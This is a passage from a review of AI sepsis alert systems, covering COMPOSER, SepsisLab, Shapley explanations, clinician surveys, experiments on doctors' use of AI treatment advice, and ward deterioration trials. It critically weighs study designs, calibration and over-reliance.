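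More than half of the estimated reduction in mortality comes from a forecast of what mortality would have been otherwise. Actual mortality fell from 10.3% before the switch to 9.5% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistical model predicted a rise to 11.4% after adjusting for the season, the patients' health and other factors. A predicted rise is reasonable because the five months included winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse, but the estimated benefit is only as reliable as this forecast. The reduction was statistically significant at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but not at the other one.

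The alerts also seem too few to explain 22 extra survivors. Nurses received about 1,120 alerts in the five months. If 20% were correct, as in the development study, they concerned at most 225 patients with sepsis, of whom about 26 would have died at the expected rate. The alerts would have to have prevented 22 of those 26 deaths. This is less implausible if live alerts were correct much more often, or if the flagged patients were much sicker than average. Some of the improvement may have come from the six months of staff training before the launch and the attention the project drew to sepsis. Boussina and colleagues also mention greater awareness as a possible explanation.

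Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours when the nurse did so and 14.5 hours when the nurse chose "No infection suspected". This comparison has the same weakness as the treatment times at Johns Hopkins, because nurses are more likely to call about patients who already look septic.

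The study had no group of patients treated at the same time without the alerts, and it did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, cites the COMPOSER research as a sign that alerts must handle uncertainty to be useful. The live study can't support that claim, because it tested the whole programme at once and did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never abstained.

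### Adding a language model

A newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, uses a language model to read doctors' notes when the score is inconclusive. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) call scores between 0.5 and 0.75 "high-uncertainty" because alerts in that range are often false. This differs from the uncertainty that leads COMPOSER to abstain, which arises when a patient's data are unlike the data it was trained on. A patient with a score in the middle range may closely resemble patients in the training data.

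Scores of 0.75 or more still trigger an alert directly. For scores in the uncertain range, the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a history of drug use. It returns yes or no for each sign, with a short reason. It does this three times and keeps the majority answer. A separate calculator then uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can look like it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

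In a test on 754 emergency visits in 2024, the positive predictive value rose from 25.1% with plain COMPOSER to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The system ran silently, so staff never saw the alerts.

The comparison favors the new version because the researchers scored patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, they counted an alert as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five. For patients without it, they counted a false alarm only if severe sepsis was ranked first. If the system ranked sepsis third for a patient who had heart failure and not sepsis, it could send an alert in practice that the study would not count as false. The reported sensitivity is also higher than it would be in general use, because the test included only patients whose score had passed 0.5 at some point.

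Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those alerts might have been useful, though independent reviewers would have been more convincing. Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34%. That result is probably out of date, because the researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, which newer models have long outperformed.

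Researchers have also used COMPOSER's score to sort patients into the categories in the treatment guidelines. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a 2025 multicentre study, classed sepsis as "probable" at a score of 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 11, and as "possible" below that. If a hospital sorted patients this way in live care, the score could affect whether a patient without shock should get antibiotics within one hour or three. An unreliable score would then matter more than it does in an alert that only prompts a nurse to check the patient.

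### SepsisLab: a range, and the test that would narrow it

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, staff can measure heart rate and temperature immediately, but laboratory results take longer. Most models fill the gaps with estimates and treat them as real results. SepsisLab (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracks how wrong each estimate could be and calculates how much those errors could change the risk score.

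For a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, the uncertainty in the risk score can be calculated by multiplying each missing test's weight by the likely error in its estimate and squaring the result. The sum over all the missing tests is the variance of the score, and its square root is the typical error. The example below uses invented figures and treats errors in the three estimates as unrelated.

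| Missing test | Change in risk per unit | Likely error in the estimate | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 10 percentage points | 1.5 units | 225 |
| White blood cell count | 1 percentage point | 5 units | 25 |
| Creatinine | 8 percentage points | 0.5 units | 16 |

The total is 266, so the typical error is about 16 percentage points, and a patient with an estimated risk of 40% has a range of 24% to 56%. Measuring lactate removes 225 from the total and cuts the typical error to about 6 points. Measuring creatinine would leave the error almost unchanged, so lactate tops the list. SepsisLab's real model is a neural network, in which a test's weight depends on the patient's other values. Yin and colleagues therefore train it to behave like a simple weighted sum for small changes in the inputs.

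The SepsisLab team tested the method on past records from Ohio State and two public databases. When they divided patients into six groups by uncertainty, predictions were less accurate in the more uncertain groups, so the range does help indicate how reliable a prediction is. Missing tests were the main source of uncertainty for the first 15 hours after admission.

At Ohio State, adding 8% of the missing values raised the AUROC to 0.93 when the software selected them, the same as using every recorded value, and to 0.81 when the researchers selected them at random. But about 30% of the patients in these records had sepsis, far more than in an ordinary emergency department. The software also sometimes selected a test that nobody had done, so the researchers substituted an estimate for the result. A hospital would have to draw blood and wait for the result, usually for 30 to 60 minutes.

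### What six clinicians made of it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, designed the SepsisLab display after interviewing five doctors and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model. All six ignored that model. One emergency doctor said the department would diagnose sepsis three to four hours later if it relied on the model. Another participant doubted that a risk score, whether 10% or 90%, would change a decision, but several wanted help choosing which tests to order.

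SepsisLab draws the patient's past and predicted risk as a line, with a grey band for the uncertainty. A ranked list of up to five missing tests appears above it. If the doctor selects a test such as lactate, a second line and band show the expected change in the prediction and its range. This lets the doctor compare tests before ordering any, although the new line is only an estimate, not a test result.

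Zhang and colleagues chose this kind of band because earlier research found that it inspires high trust, though they acknowledge that other ways of showing uncertainty lead to more accurate judgements of risk. Their choice is questionable for a safety feature, because a display of uncertainty should sometimes make a doctor trust the prediction less.

The same six people then tried the prototype in sessions of about 30 minutes, using data from ten past patients, half of whom had sepsis. All six liked the forecast and the suggested tests. One warned against "giving too much information at once" and proposed revealing it in steps. Another joked that if the model needed certain tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". The remark suggests a new form of automation bias, in which a doctor orders a blood test because the software suggests it rather than because the result could change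 the patient's treatment.

The sessions show that the idea appeals to a few experienced clinicians. They provide no evidence about patient outcomes, because nobody used the prototype to treat a patient. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the display made diagnoses faster or more accurate, or how many extra tests it would prompt. All the participants came from one hospital, and their own complaints had shaped the design, which made a favourable reaction more likely. Yin and colleagues described work to connect SepsisLab to Ohio State's record system and test it with more clinicians, but reported no results from live use.

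### Hiding weak predictions in a simulation

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied the use of a second model to hide predictions that are probably wrong or highly uncertain. They compared this with showing every prediction and with leaving clinicians to decide alone. Their simulated clinicians saw either an ordinary prediction or nothing, so the study did not test a display of uncertainty.

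The study used emergency records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital, and did not concern sepsis. The tasks were to predict at triage who would die or need intensive care within a day, and to predict at discharge who would return within 30 days. The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how the clinicians would respond to a prediction. The simulated clinicians always accepted a warning about patients who were elderly, had many illnesses, took many medicines or had a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted 20% of warnings. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

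When the prediction model was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who saw only some of its predictions did better than clinicians working alone. Using the model's uncertainty to decide which predictions to hide sometimes improved the results further.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether suppression affected groups of patients differently. They compared white patients with all others, patients under 50 with older ones, and men with everyone else. For each pair, they averaged the gaps in the share of true cases caught and in the false alarm rate. If a system caught 70% of true cases in one group and 60% in the other, with false alarm rates of 20% and 10%, the average gap would be 10 percentage points.

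Suppression did not widen these gaps compared with clinicians alone when the model was better than the clinicians. When the clinicians were better, their own decisions were fairer or about equally fair. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the model outperforms its staff before expecting suppression to be safe for all groups. The researchers summed the gaps for race, age and gender, so an improvement for one group could hide a loss for another.

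The simulation can't capture the most worrying effect of showing no warning, which is that it might reassure clinicians. Its clinicians kept to their original decision when they saw no warning. On a real ward, a nurse who expects the software to give warnings might check a patient less closely when none appears.

### Silence or a range

Abstention spares staff some weak alerts without adding to their work. But it disadvantages the few septic patients for whom COMPOSER gives no prediction for hours, or at all. If the screen looks the same for these patients as for low-risk ones, staff won't know to look at them more closely.

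A displayed range keeps that information, but the doctor has to work out whether it spans the threshold for acting. As with statins, the range matters only when it does. One of SepsisLab's clinicians said that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, which leaves little time to work this out.

The two methods also detect different problems. The band in the SepsisLab prototype reflects only missing values. A patient with a rare illness and a full set of blood results could therefore get a narrow band around a badly wrong score, whereas COMPOSER might flag the patient as unlike those it was trained on and give no prediction. But COMPOSER would not show the doctor which test might resolve a doubtful case.

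A hospital could combine these approaches by showing the word "indeterminate" with a reason. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) proposed separating indeterminate patients with many missing results from the rest, so that the screen could recommend further tests. They cited an experiment in which people corrected more of a model's mistakes when a message pointed out unusual cases. Such a message would appear often for sepsis, because COMPOSER abstained in about one hour in seven for non-septic emergency patients. It would probably have to be a passive display to avoid adding to alert fatigue.

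## What clinicians ask to see, and what explanations and advice do to their decisions

A range around a risk score helps only if clinicians want to know how reliable the score is, and few ask about that. In surveys and interviews, they ask for the patient's trends, the values behind the score, evidence that the model works and a suggested next step. They like explanations and usually read them correctly, but the main study of explanations for a sepsis tool did not test whether explanations help clinicians tell true alerts from false ones. The best evidence on decisions comes from experiments with treatment advice. In the largest, 228 doctors often turned poor advice into a better plan but sometimes followed it, and no way of presenting the advice led to significantly better decisions than giving no advice.

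### What clinicians say they want

In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact*, Payne and colleagues (2024) gave 12 clinicians simulated records of patients who might have sepsis, with a score for each patient's risk of getting worse. The clinicians analysed their first case without mentioning the score. They discussed it in later cases, after the interviewers had asked about it, but were unsure how to interpret or use it. They wanted to see what went into the score, how it had changed over time, and how its developers had built and tested it.

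They thought the score would be most useful in a list of many patients, where it could help staff decide whom to see first. Ranking patients doesn't require well-calibrated scores.

The University of Pennsylvania's health system surveyed staff five months after it introduced a machine-learning sepsis alert. Its conference abstract, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, reports a likelihood ratio of 13 for the alert. If 2% of patients have sepsis, about 21% of flagged patients would have it, which is good by the standards of these systems. Yet *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports that staff in this survey, and in one about an earlier version, saw little clinical relevance in the alerts and thought they were unlikely to change treatment.

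In that later Penn study, six nurses and nine prescribers (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) described what they would want from a new alert. They wanted to see trends in temperature, heart rate and laboratory results, and which values had driven the prediction. One nurse complained about alerts set off by a heart rate of 120 in a patient who was getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. Prescribers also asked for past antibiotics and culture results, which affect the choice of drug. Nurses were more interested in an alert that would help them make a patient's case to the doctor. Both groups wanted the alert to lead to a definite step, such as another test, closer monitoring or antibiotics. All 15 had less than ten years' hospital experience, so more senior staff might have different priorities.

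Many of the clinicians also wanted the risk as a plain number, and suggested that an 80% chance of septic shock within 24 hours would prompt them to act. Current models can rarely support such a message. At most thresholds hospitals use, an accurate message would give a chance of sepsis between 10% and 25%. One doctor said that a 30% risk of death would make them more willing to start antibiotics, so a badly calibrated number could directly change treatment. The error can be large, as at Duke, where the high-risk threshold of 60% corresponded to a 20% chance of sepsis.

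Trainee doctors asked for less interruption. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainees at a Pennsylvania hospital in 2022 about a rule-based alert that popped up when they opened a patient's chart. Only 92 of 673 replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Among the 67 who criticised the alert or its linked treatment tool, 75% said it flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69% said it flagged patients already on treatment. Their most popular suggestions were an alert that does not interrupt (40%) and an option to respond that treatment had already begun (34%). Almost a third wanted to remove both tools.

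The missing answer also matters to anyone who reviews overrides. Doctors could record that they suspected a non-infectious cause, that the patient had just had surgery or that they planned end-of-life care, but not that they were already treating the patient for sepsis. Doctors in that position had to pick a false reason or close the alert without one, and either choice would make a correct alert look wrong or ignored.

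Opinions of other systems are less hostile. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, 77% of 114 staff who had received COMPOSER alerts were positive or neutral about their usefulness, though this combined figure doesn't show how many were positive. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. Understanding an AI's output increases trust, according to 79% of respondents, and 79% also saw over-reliance as a danger to patients. Together, these answers point to a problem, because explanations would weaken the human check if they raised trust in wrong alerts as much as in right ones.

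The four main requests would help with different parts of the decision:

| Request | What it helps a clinician judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | Whether the patient is getting worse | Whether infection is the cause |
| Values behind the score | Whether something harmless explains the alert | How often such alerts are right |
| Validation evidence | How much weight the alerts deserve in general | Whether this alert is right |
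| Suggested action | What to do next if the patient has sepsis | Whether the patient has it |

None of these shows a clinician how reliable the score is for this particular patient. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from 158 critical care doctors who had just used AI treatment advice. Twenty-three wanted a causal explanation, 13 wanted references to published research, four wanted to know the AI's accuracy, and two its confidence. The study's displays gave no measure of confidence, so some doctors may have valued one without thinking to ask for it.

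### Shapley values and the Sepsis ImmunoScore

Shapley values can show what is behind a score by dividing the prediction among its inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a model uses only lactate and temperature, and predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for the average patient and 40% for one particular patient. With this patient's lactate and an average temperature, the predicted risk would be 25%. With this patient's temperature and an average lactate, it would be 15%. The credit each input gets depends on which one enters the calculation first, so the method averages over every possible order.

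| Order of entry | Points from lactate | Points from temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then temperature | 15 | 15 |
| Temperature, then lactate | 25 | 5 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 10 |

The two Shapley values add up to 30 points, the gap between this patient and the average one. TREWS assigns its stars by replacing one value at a time with the average. Here, that method would give lactate 25 points and temperature 15, a total of 40, because each value has more effect when the other is also abnormal. Real models have many more inputs. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive care patient with a predicted 84% risk of death, 31 points of which came from the ratio of two blood proteins.

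Shapley values show how much each input contributed to the model's score. A large positive Shapley value for lactate means that lactate raised the score, but not that an infection raised the lactate. Shapley values also don't show whether the score is well calibrated, since the method divides the score among the inputs in the same way whether or not it is correct.

*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) tested Shapley values with the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The FDA authorised this tool in 2024 as the first AI diagnostic for sepsis, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. Fifteen nurses and 15 prescribers each completed eight assessments based on real cases, and saw the display with and without the values. They read the values correctly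 in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the display with the values.

They also said in all 240 assessments that the values had improved their understanding of how the software reached its result, including the five in which they misread the values. Their own reports were therefore not a reliable measure of whether they understood the software better.

The study shows that clinicians can read Shapley values and like having them, but it did not measure their decisions. An explanation could help a nurse whose patient has just got out of bed, because she would see that heart rate had raised the score and could discount the score. An explanation could also make a false alert more persuasive by listing several abnormal values that have nothing to do with infection.

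Researchers could find out which effect is larger by giving clinicians a mix of true and false alerts, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they confirm. The doctors at Johns Hopkins confirmed 71% of alerts for septic patients and 25% of alerts for other patients, so a confirmation multiplied the odds of sepsis by 2.8. If better explanations raised these figures to 80% and 40%, doctors would miss fewer septic patients, but a confirmation would multiply the odds by only 2. They would agree with the software more often but, on the whole, be worse at telling its true alerts from its false ones.

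### Clinicians who negotiate with advice

Experiments on treatment advice come closer to measuring this, although they concern a later decision than the one an alert prompts. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, using real data. The clinicians chose whether to change each patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

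The clinicians treated one patient without advice and three with recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician. This research model sorts patients into 750 groups and picks the treatment associated with the best survival in each group's past records. The advice came once as plain text, once with a chart of Shapley values and once with a chart comparing five treatments.

On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful with the Shapley chart than as plain text, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.1 points more positive. But the chart had no visible effect on whether they took the advice. They chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with each of the three displays. Without advice, 33% chose the same treatment.

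With only 24 decisions per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The clinicians also saw the displays in a fixed order, starting with plain text, so some of the better ratings may have come from growing used to the tool. More agreement with the model would not necessarily have been an improvement, because the researchers chose cases where the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and nobody knew which treatment was best.

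Another problem with the Shapley chart was that it showed which values had placed the patient in a particular group, but not why patients in that group should get fluids. One participant could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value, would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. An alert is easier to explain in this respect because the clinician wants to understand the score itself. Explanations also took effort to use, and clinicians rated cases about a point harder with the chart comparing treatments than with no AI.

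The researchers sorted the 24 clinicians by how they used the advice:

| Group | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

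Negotiation, in which clinicians accepted only part of a recommendation, was the most common behaviour. One doctor agreed with a recommendation to give fluids and a vasopressor, but would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. Others accepted the type of treatment but not the dose. One recommendation was for 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

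A record of accepted and overridden advice would describe the three clinicians in the "consider" group well but the 12 negotiators badly. It would also leave out some effects on those who ignored the advice, one of whom said a recommendation had made them think harder about starting a vasopressor, although they did not start one. Seniority did not explain the differences, as both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians.

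Eleven of the 24 said they would have liked to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how blood pressure responded, or by using ultrasound. One said that if the AI disagreed with them about fluids, they would go into the room and do these tests. This is close to the ideal response to a sepsis alert, because the disagreement leads the doctor to collect evidence the software lacks. Several also said they would decide how far to trust such a tool before using it, based on published trials.

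### Information that changed a doctor's thinking

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of an AI display affect doctors' reasoning. They gave 25 doctors in specialist training four complicated sepsis cases, three of them with an AI display. Seven displays combined eight kinds of information, including risk scores, recommendations, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and features that were typical or unusual for such patients.

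Merely mentioning a treatment made doctors more likely to consider it. In one case, a man in his seventies needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because of fluid building up in his body. Of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered giving them, and nine of those did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The displays clearly changed some treatment plans, but the study did not assess whether the new plans were better.

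Flagging an unusual feature prompted doctors to investigate it, which in one case led most of them to the opposite of what the flag seemed to suggest. For a woman in her sixties, one display pointed out a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. Her case notes included a recent heart scan that had found no significant valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked further into her heart function, concluded that the old diagnosis no longer applied and decided that she could take more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

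The list of typical features, the closest thing to an ordinary explanation, had no observable influence. Doctors seemed to use information that challenged their view of the patient and ignore information that fitted it. If the same is true of alerts, pointing out one finding that doesn't fit sepsis could be more useful than listing five that do. Researchers would need to test this, because doctors might also use such a finding as an excuse to dismiss a true alert.

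Displays of what colleagues did for similar patients could make doctors doubt their own plans. One doctor wanted to give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another way to prevent fluid overload. Colleagues' choices are weak evidence for changing a plan, because they don't show how the patients fared. In the 2023 study, some clinicians feared that such displays would steer beginners towards common mistakes.

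For the hardest cases, the doctors preferred what one called "true data", meaning concrete figures from identifiable groups of patients. A sepsis alert could give similar figures, for example that 14 of the last 100 patients flagged with results like these had sepsis. That would combine two things clinicians ask for, the values behind the score and evidence of accuracy. It would also reveal poor calibration, which a bare score can hide. Choosing the comparison group would be difficult, since a patient with a rare illness may have few close matches.

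Timing also mattered. One doctor wanted to look through the patient's information before seeing anyone else's view. Another would pay attention to an unusual feature only if the initial treatment wasn't working. The researchers also followed six intensive care teams on their rounds, where one clinician wanted a tool that would interrupt habitual thinking and make the doctor "take a step back and pause".

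Each combination of case and display had only five or six decisions, so these findings are more useful as ideas for designers than as estimates of how often each effect occurs.

### The experiment with 228 doctors

To measure whether advice improved decisions, Sivaraman and colleagues asked five experienced intensive care doctors to rate every available treatment for six written cases from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). These doctors did not see the AI's advice. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, of which one to four were optimal.

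The advice came from a model that finds the 100 most similar past patients and compares death rates among those who received different treatments. Doctors tend to withdraw fluids and vasopressors from patients who are recovering, so the comparison can make withdrawal look safer than it is for patients who still need them. The model matches patients on their measurements to limit this problem, but it cannot match them on factors missing from the record.

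In the records of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations seemed better overall than what doctors had done. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers chose complicated cases for the experiment because doctors most need help with them and the model's advice was likely to be flawed.

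Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical care doctors completed the study online. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each doctor decided on four to six cases. One of these, chosen at random, came without advice and served as the comparison.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If doctors had always followed the advice |
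|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest, with a rate 9 percentage points higher, but its p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.077, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The only significant difference between formats was that doctors did better with one recommendation than with options to avoid.

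Other analyses of the data give somewhat different results. The researchers had originally planned to compare the panel's full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal decisions. On that measure, giving one recommendation was better than giving options to avoid, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). In a further analysis that counted any treatment that was good enough and adjusted for the quality of the advice, the single recommendation did beat no advice. A modest benefit is therefore plausible but not established by this experiment.

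The gap between the two columns is the firmer result. If doctors had always followed the single recommendation, they would have made an optimal decision 31.8% of the time, far less often than without advice. They actually made one 56.3% of the time. A hospital that judged this model only by the quality of its recommendations would have expected it to worsen these decisions.

### How doctors improved poor advice

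Doctors did not achieve this simply by ignoring the bad recommendations. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with the amount of fluid on one axis and vasopressor use on the other. They called a treatment "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation on one axis and differed by one step on the other. For example, if the AI recommended fluids alone, the same fluids with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

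When the single recommendation was poor, the share of doctors who chose an adjacent treatment rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it, whereas the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were also much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

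One case was a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure was 71/53 after a litre of fluid, and faint crackles in her lungs suggested that she might not tolerate much more. With the AI's recommendation on screen, the share of doctors who made a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid rose by 24 percentage points. The AI could not have recommended this plan, because it could not propose a treatment that depended on the result of another.

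Sivaraman and colleagues think that when doctors disagreed with the AI's advice, it made them reconsider the case. Doctors who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", much like the doctor at Duke who imagined the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs. But only seven doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation.

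Doctors could produce much of the same pattern by simply compromising between their own plan and the AI's, since this would often lead them to a treatment next to the recommended one on the grid. In the cases with poor advice, most of the best treatments happened to be there, so compromising would have helped even doctors who gave the matter little thought. If the best treatments had been at the opposite end of the grid, compromising would have led doctors away from them. The single recommendation was probably optimal in two of the six cases, which leaves about four for studying how doctors respond to poor advice.

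### Where doctors still relied on the advice too much

Some doctors adjusted poor advice, but others accepted it unchanged. When shown a single recommendation, 26.8% of doctors chose exactly the treatment it named, compared with 8.0% of those given no advice. This increase was not significantly larger for good recommendations than for poor ones.

Giving doctors a list of options to consider was meant to leave them freer to think, but it led to clearer over-reliance. Poor options raised the share of doctors choosing one of them from 1.8% without advice to 17.8%, and good options raised it from 29.7% to 57.2%. The shift towards the listed options was not significantly larger when the options were good.

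Warnings about treatments to avoid had the reverse effect. When the AI warned against a high-quality treatment, 15.5% of doctors without advice chose a treatment on the warning list, compared with 4.1% of those who saw the warning, so a wrong warning could do harm. In the other cases the warnings made little difference, because few doctors would have chosen those treatments anyway.

The longer lists may have taken attention away from the patient. Some doctors found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Yet doctors' overall ratings of the AI's usefulness and ease of use did not differ significantly between the formats. A hospital that asked its staff which format they liked could not have learned from their answers that one format led to worse decisions than another.

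The participants' experience probably limited their over-reliance. More than nine in ten had worked in intensive care for at least five years, and 78% called themselves experts in treating sepsis. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers did far worse than experts when the AI was wrong. Junior doctors and nurses, who receive many sepsis alerts, may find it harder to improve on poor advice.

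### From treatment advice to sepsis alerts

These doctors already knew their patients had sepsis and were deciding how to treat them. An alert concerns the earlier question of whether a patient has sepsis, and usually allows only two answers, which leaves clinicians less room to adapt a poor suggestion. They can still act on an alert in part, by examining the patient sooner or repeating a lactate test without starting antibiotics. Some doctors at Duke did this after rejecting an alert. Hospitals can count such responses only if they record the tests and examinations that follow a dismissal, as well as the dismissal itself.

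Working conditions in the experiment were also very different from those in a hospital. Participants took a median of 106 seconds over each written case, with no time limit, no other patients waiting and the relevant facts already on one page. An emergency doctor who is constantly interrupted might have no time to turn a poor suggestion into a better plan, and might just accept or dismiss it. But a doctor on the ward can examine the patient, which participants could not do, and many clinicians consider an examination the most reliable way to settle a disagreement with software.

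Participants saw at most five pieces of advice each, so the experiment could not show how people behave after months of mostly false alerts. Repeated errors might make staff more careful or cause alert fatigue. The single recommendation was correct about a third of the time, which is more often than most sepsis alerts are.

The findings on over-reliance probably carry over to sepsis alerts better than the finding that one recommendation works best. They show that experienced doctors can abandon a good decision because a screen labels it risky, even when they have time to think. A "low risk" label could similarly lead a nurse to dismiss a correct suspicion of sepsis. An experiment to measure this would have to include septic patients the software had missed, as well as true and false alerts.

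## Trials that differ in how much response they demand

The experiments with treatment advice measured doctors' on-screen decisions, whereas hospital trials can show whether patients fare better. These trials differ in how much staff had to do in response to the software. Some only displayed a risk score. In others, hospitals expected staff to acknowledge an alert, or the software notified a rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to ward patients in danger. Results do not improve steadily as the demands rise. Of two large randomised trials of passive displays, one found no benefit and the other found about a third fewer deaths. None of the studies randomly assigned how staff were required to respond, and several concern patients getting worse for any reason, not only sepsis.

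### Displays with no required response

The University of Virginia tested a display called CoMET on an 85-bed ward for heart patients. CoMET combines heart monitor signals, laboratory results and nurses' measurements, and estimates every 15 minutes how far a patient's risk of deteriorating has risen above normal. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which cover 10,422 inpatient visits. Every two months, the researchers randomly chose which rooms' scores would appear on screens.

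*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial protocol that puts a lot of effort into getting staff to notice the scores. Research coordinators bring up the display on ward rounds, and nurses check it when they take vital signs. If a score rises by two or more within three hours, the guidelines suggest that the nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor or nurse practitioner, but the nurse does not have to act. A nurse would see such a rise about once every three shifts.

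The display did not change the main outcome, hours without a deterioration event in the first 21 days. Events were death, cardiac arrest, and emergency intubation, surgery or transfer to intensive care. Among patients who had an event, those in display beds went longer before it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial could have missed a benefit. The protocol assumed that the displays would not influence which bed a patient got, but Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of display beds, and tended to move sicker patients into them. The analysis stopped following these patients when they moved. Clinicians evidently valued the displays, and these moves weakened the trial's test of them. The choice of outcome could also have hidden a benefit, because if a rising score led staff to send a patient to intensive care sooner,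 the transfer counted as a failure even if it saved the patient's life.

A Dutch trial described by ReachMD randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients to standard care or to care by doctors who could also see a score based on laboratory results, age and sex. The doctors looked at the score only after assessing the patient and making a preliminary plan. They rarely changed the plan, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups.

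Still, a display alone can sometimes help. The Virginia protocol cites an earlier trial in more than 3,000 babies with very low birth weight, in which showing staff a risk score based on heart rate patterns cut mortality by 20%. That score was designed to detect sepsis in one kind of patient, while CoMET covered many kinds of deterioration in adults with various illnesses.

### SCREEN: alerts that staff were expected to acknowledge

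The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested a sepsis alert based on a simple rule, the qSOFA score, rather than machine learning (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). The score gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and two points within 12 hours triggered an alert. The alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it and document their response, according to NEJM Clinician.

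The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, in random order. The software ran from the start on 45 wards in five hospitals, with its alerts hidden. The researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards at a time, mostly every two months, between October 2019 and July 2021. The final analysis covered 60,055 patients on 43 wards.

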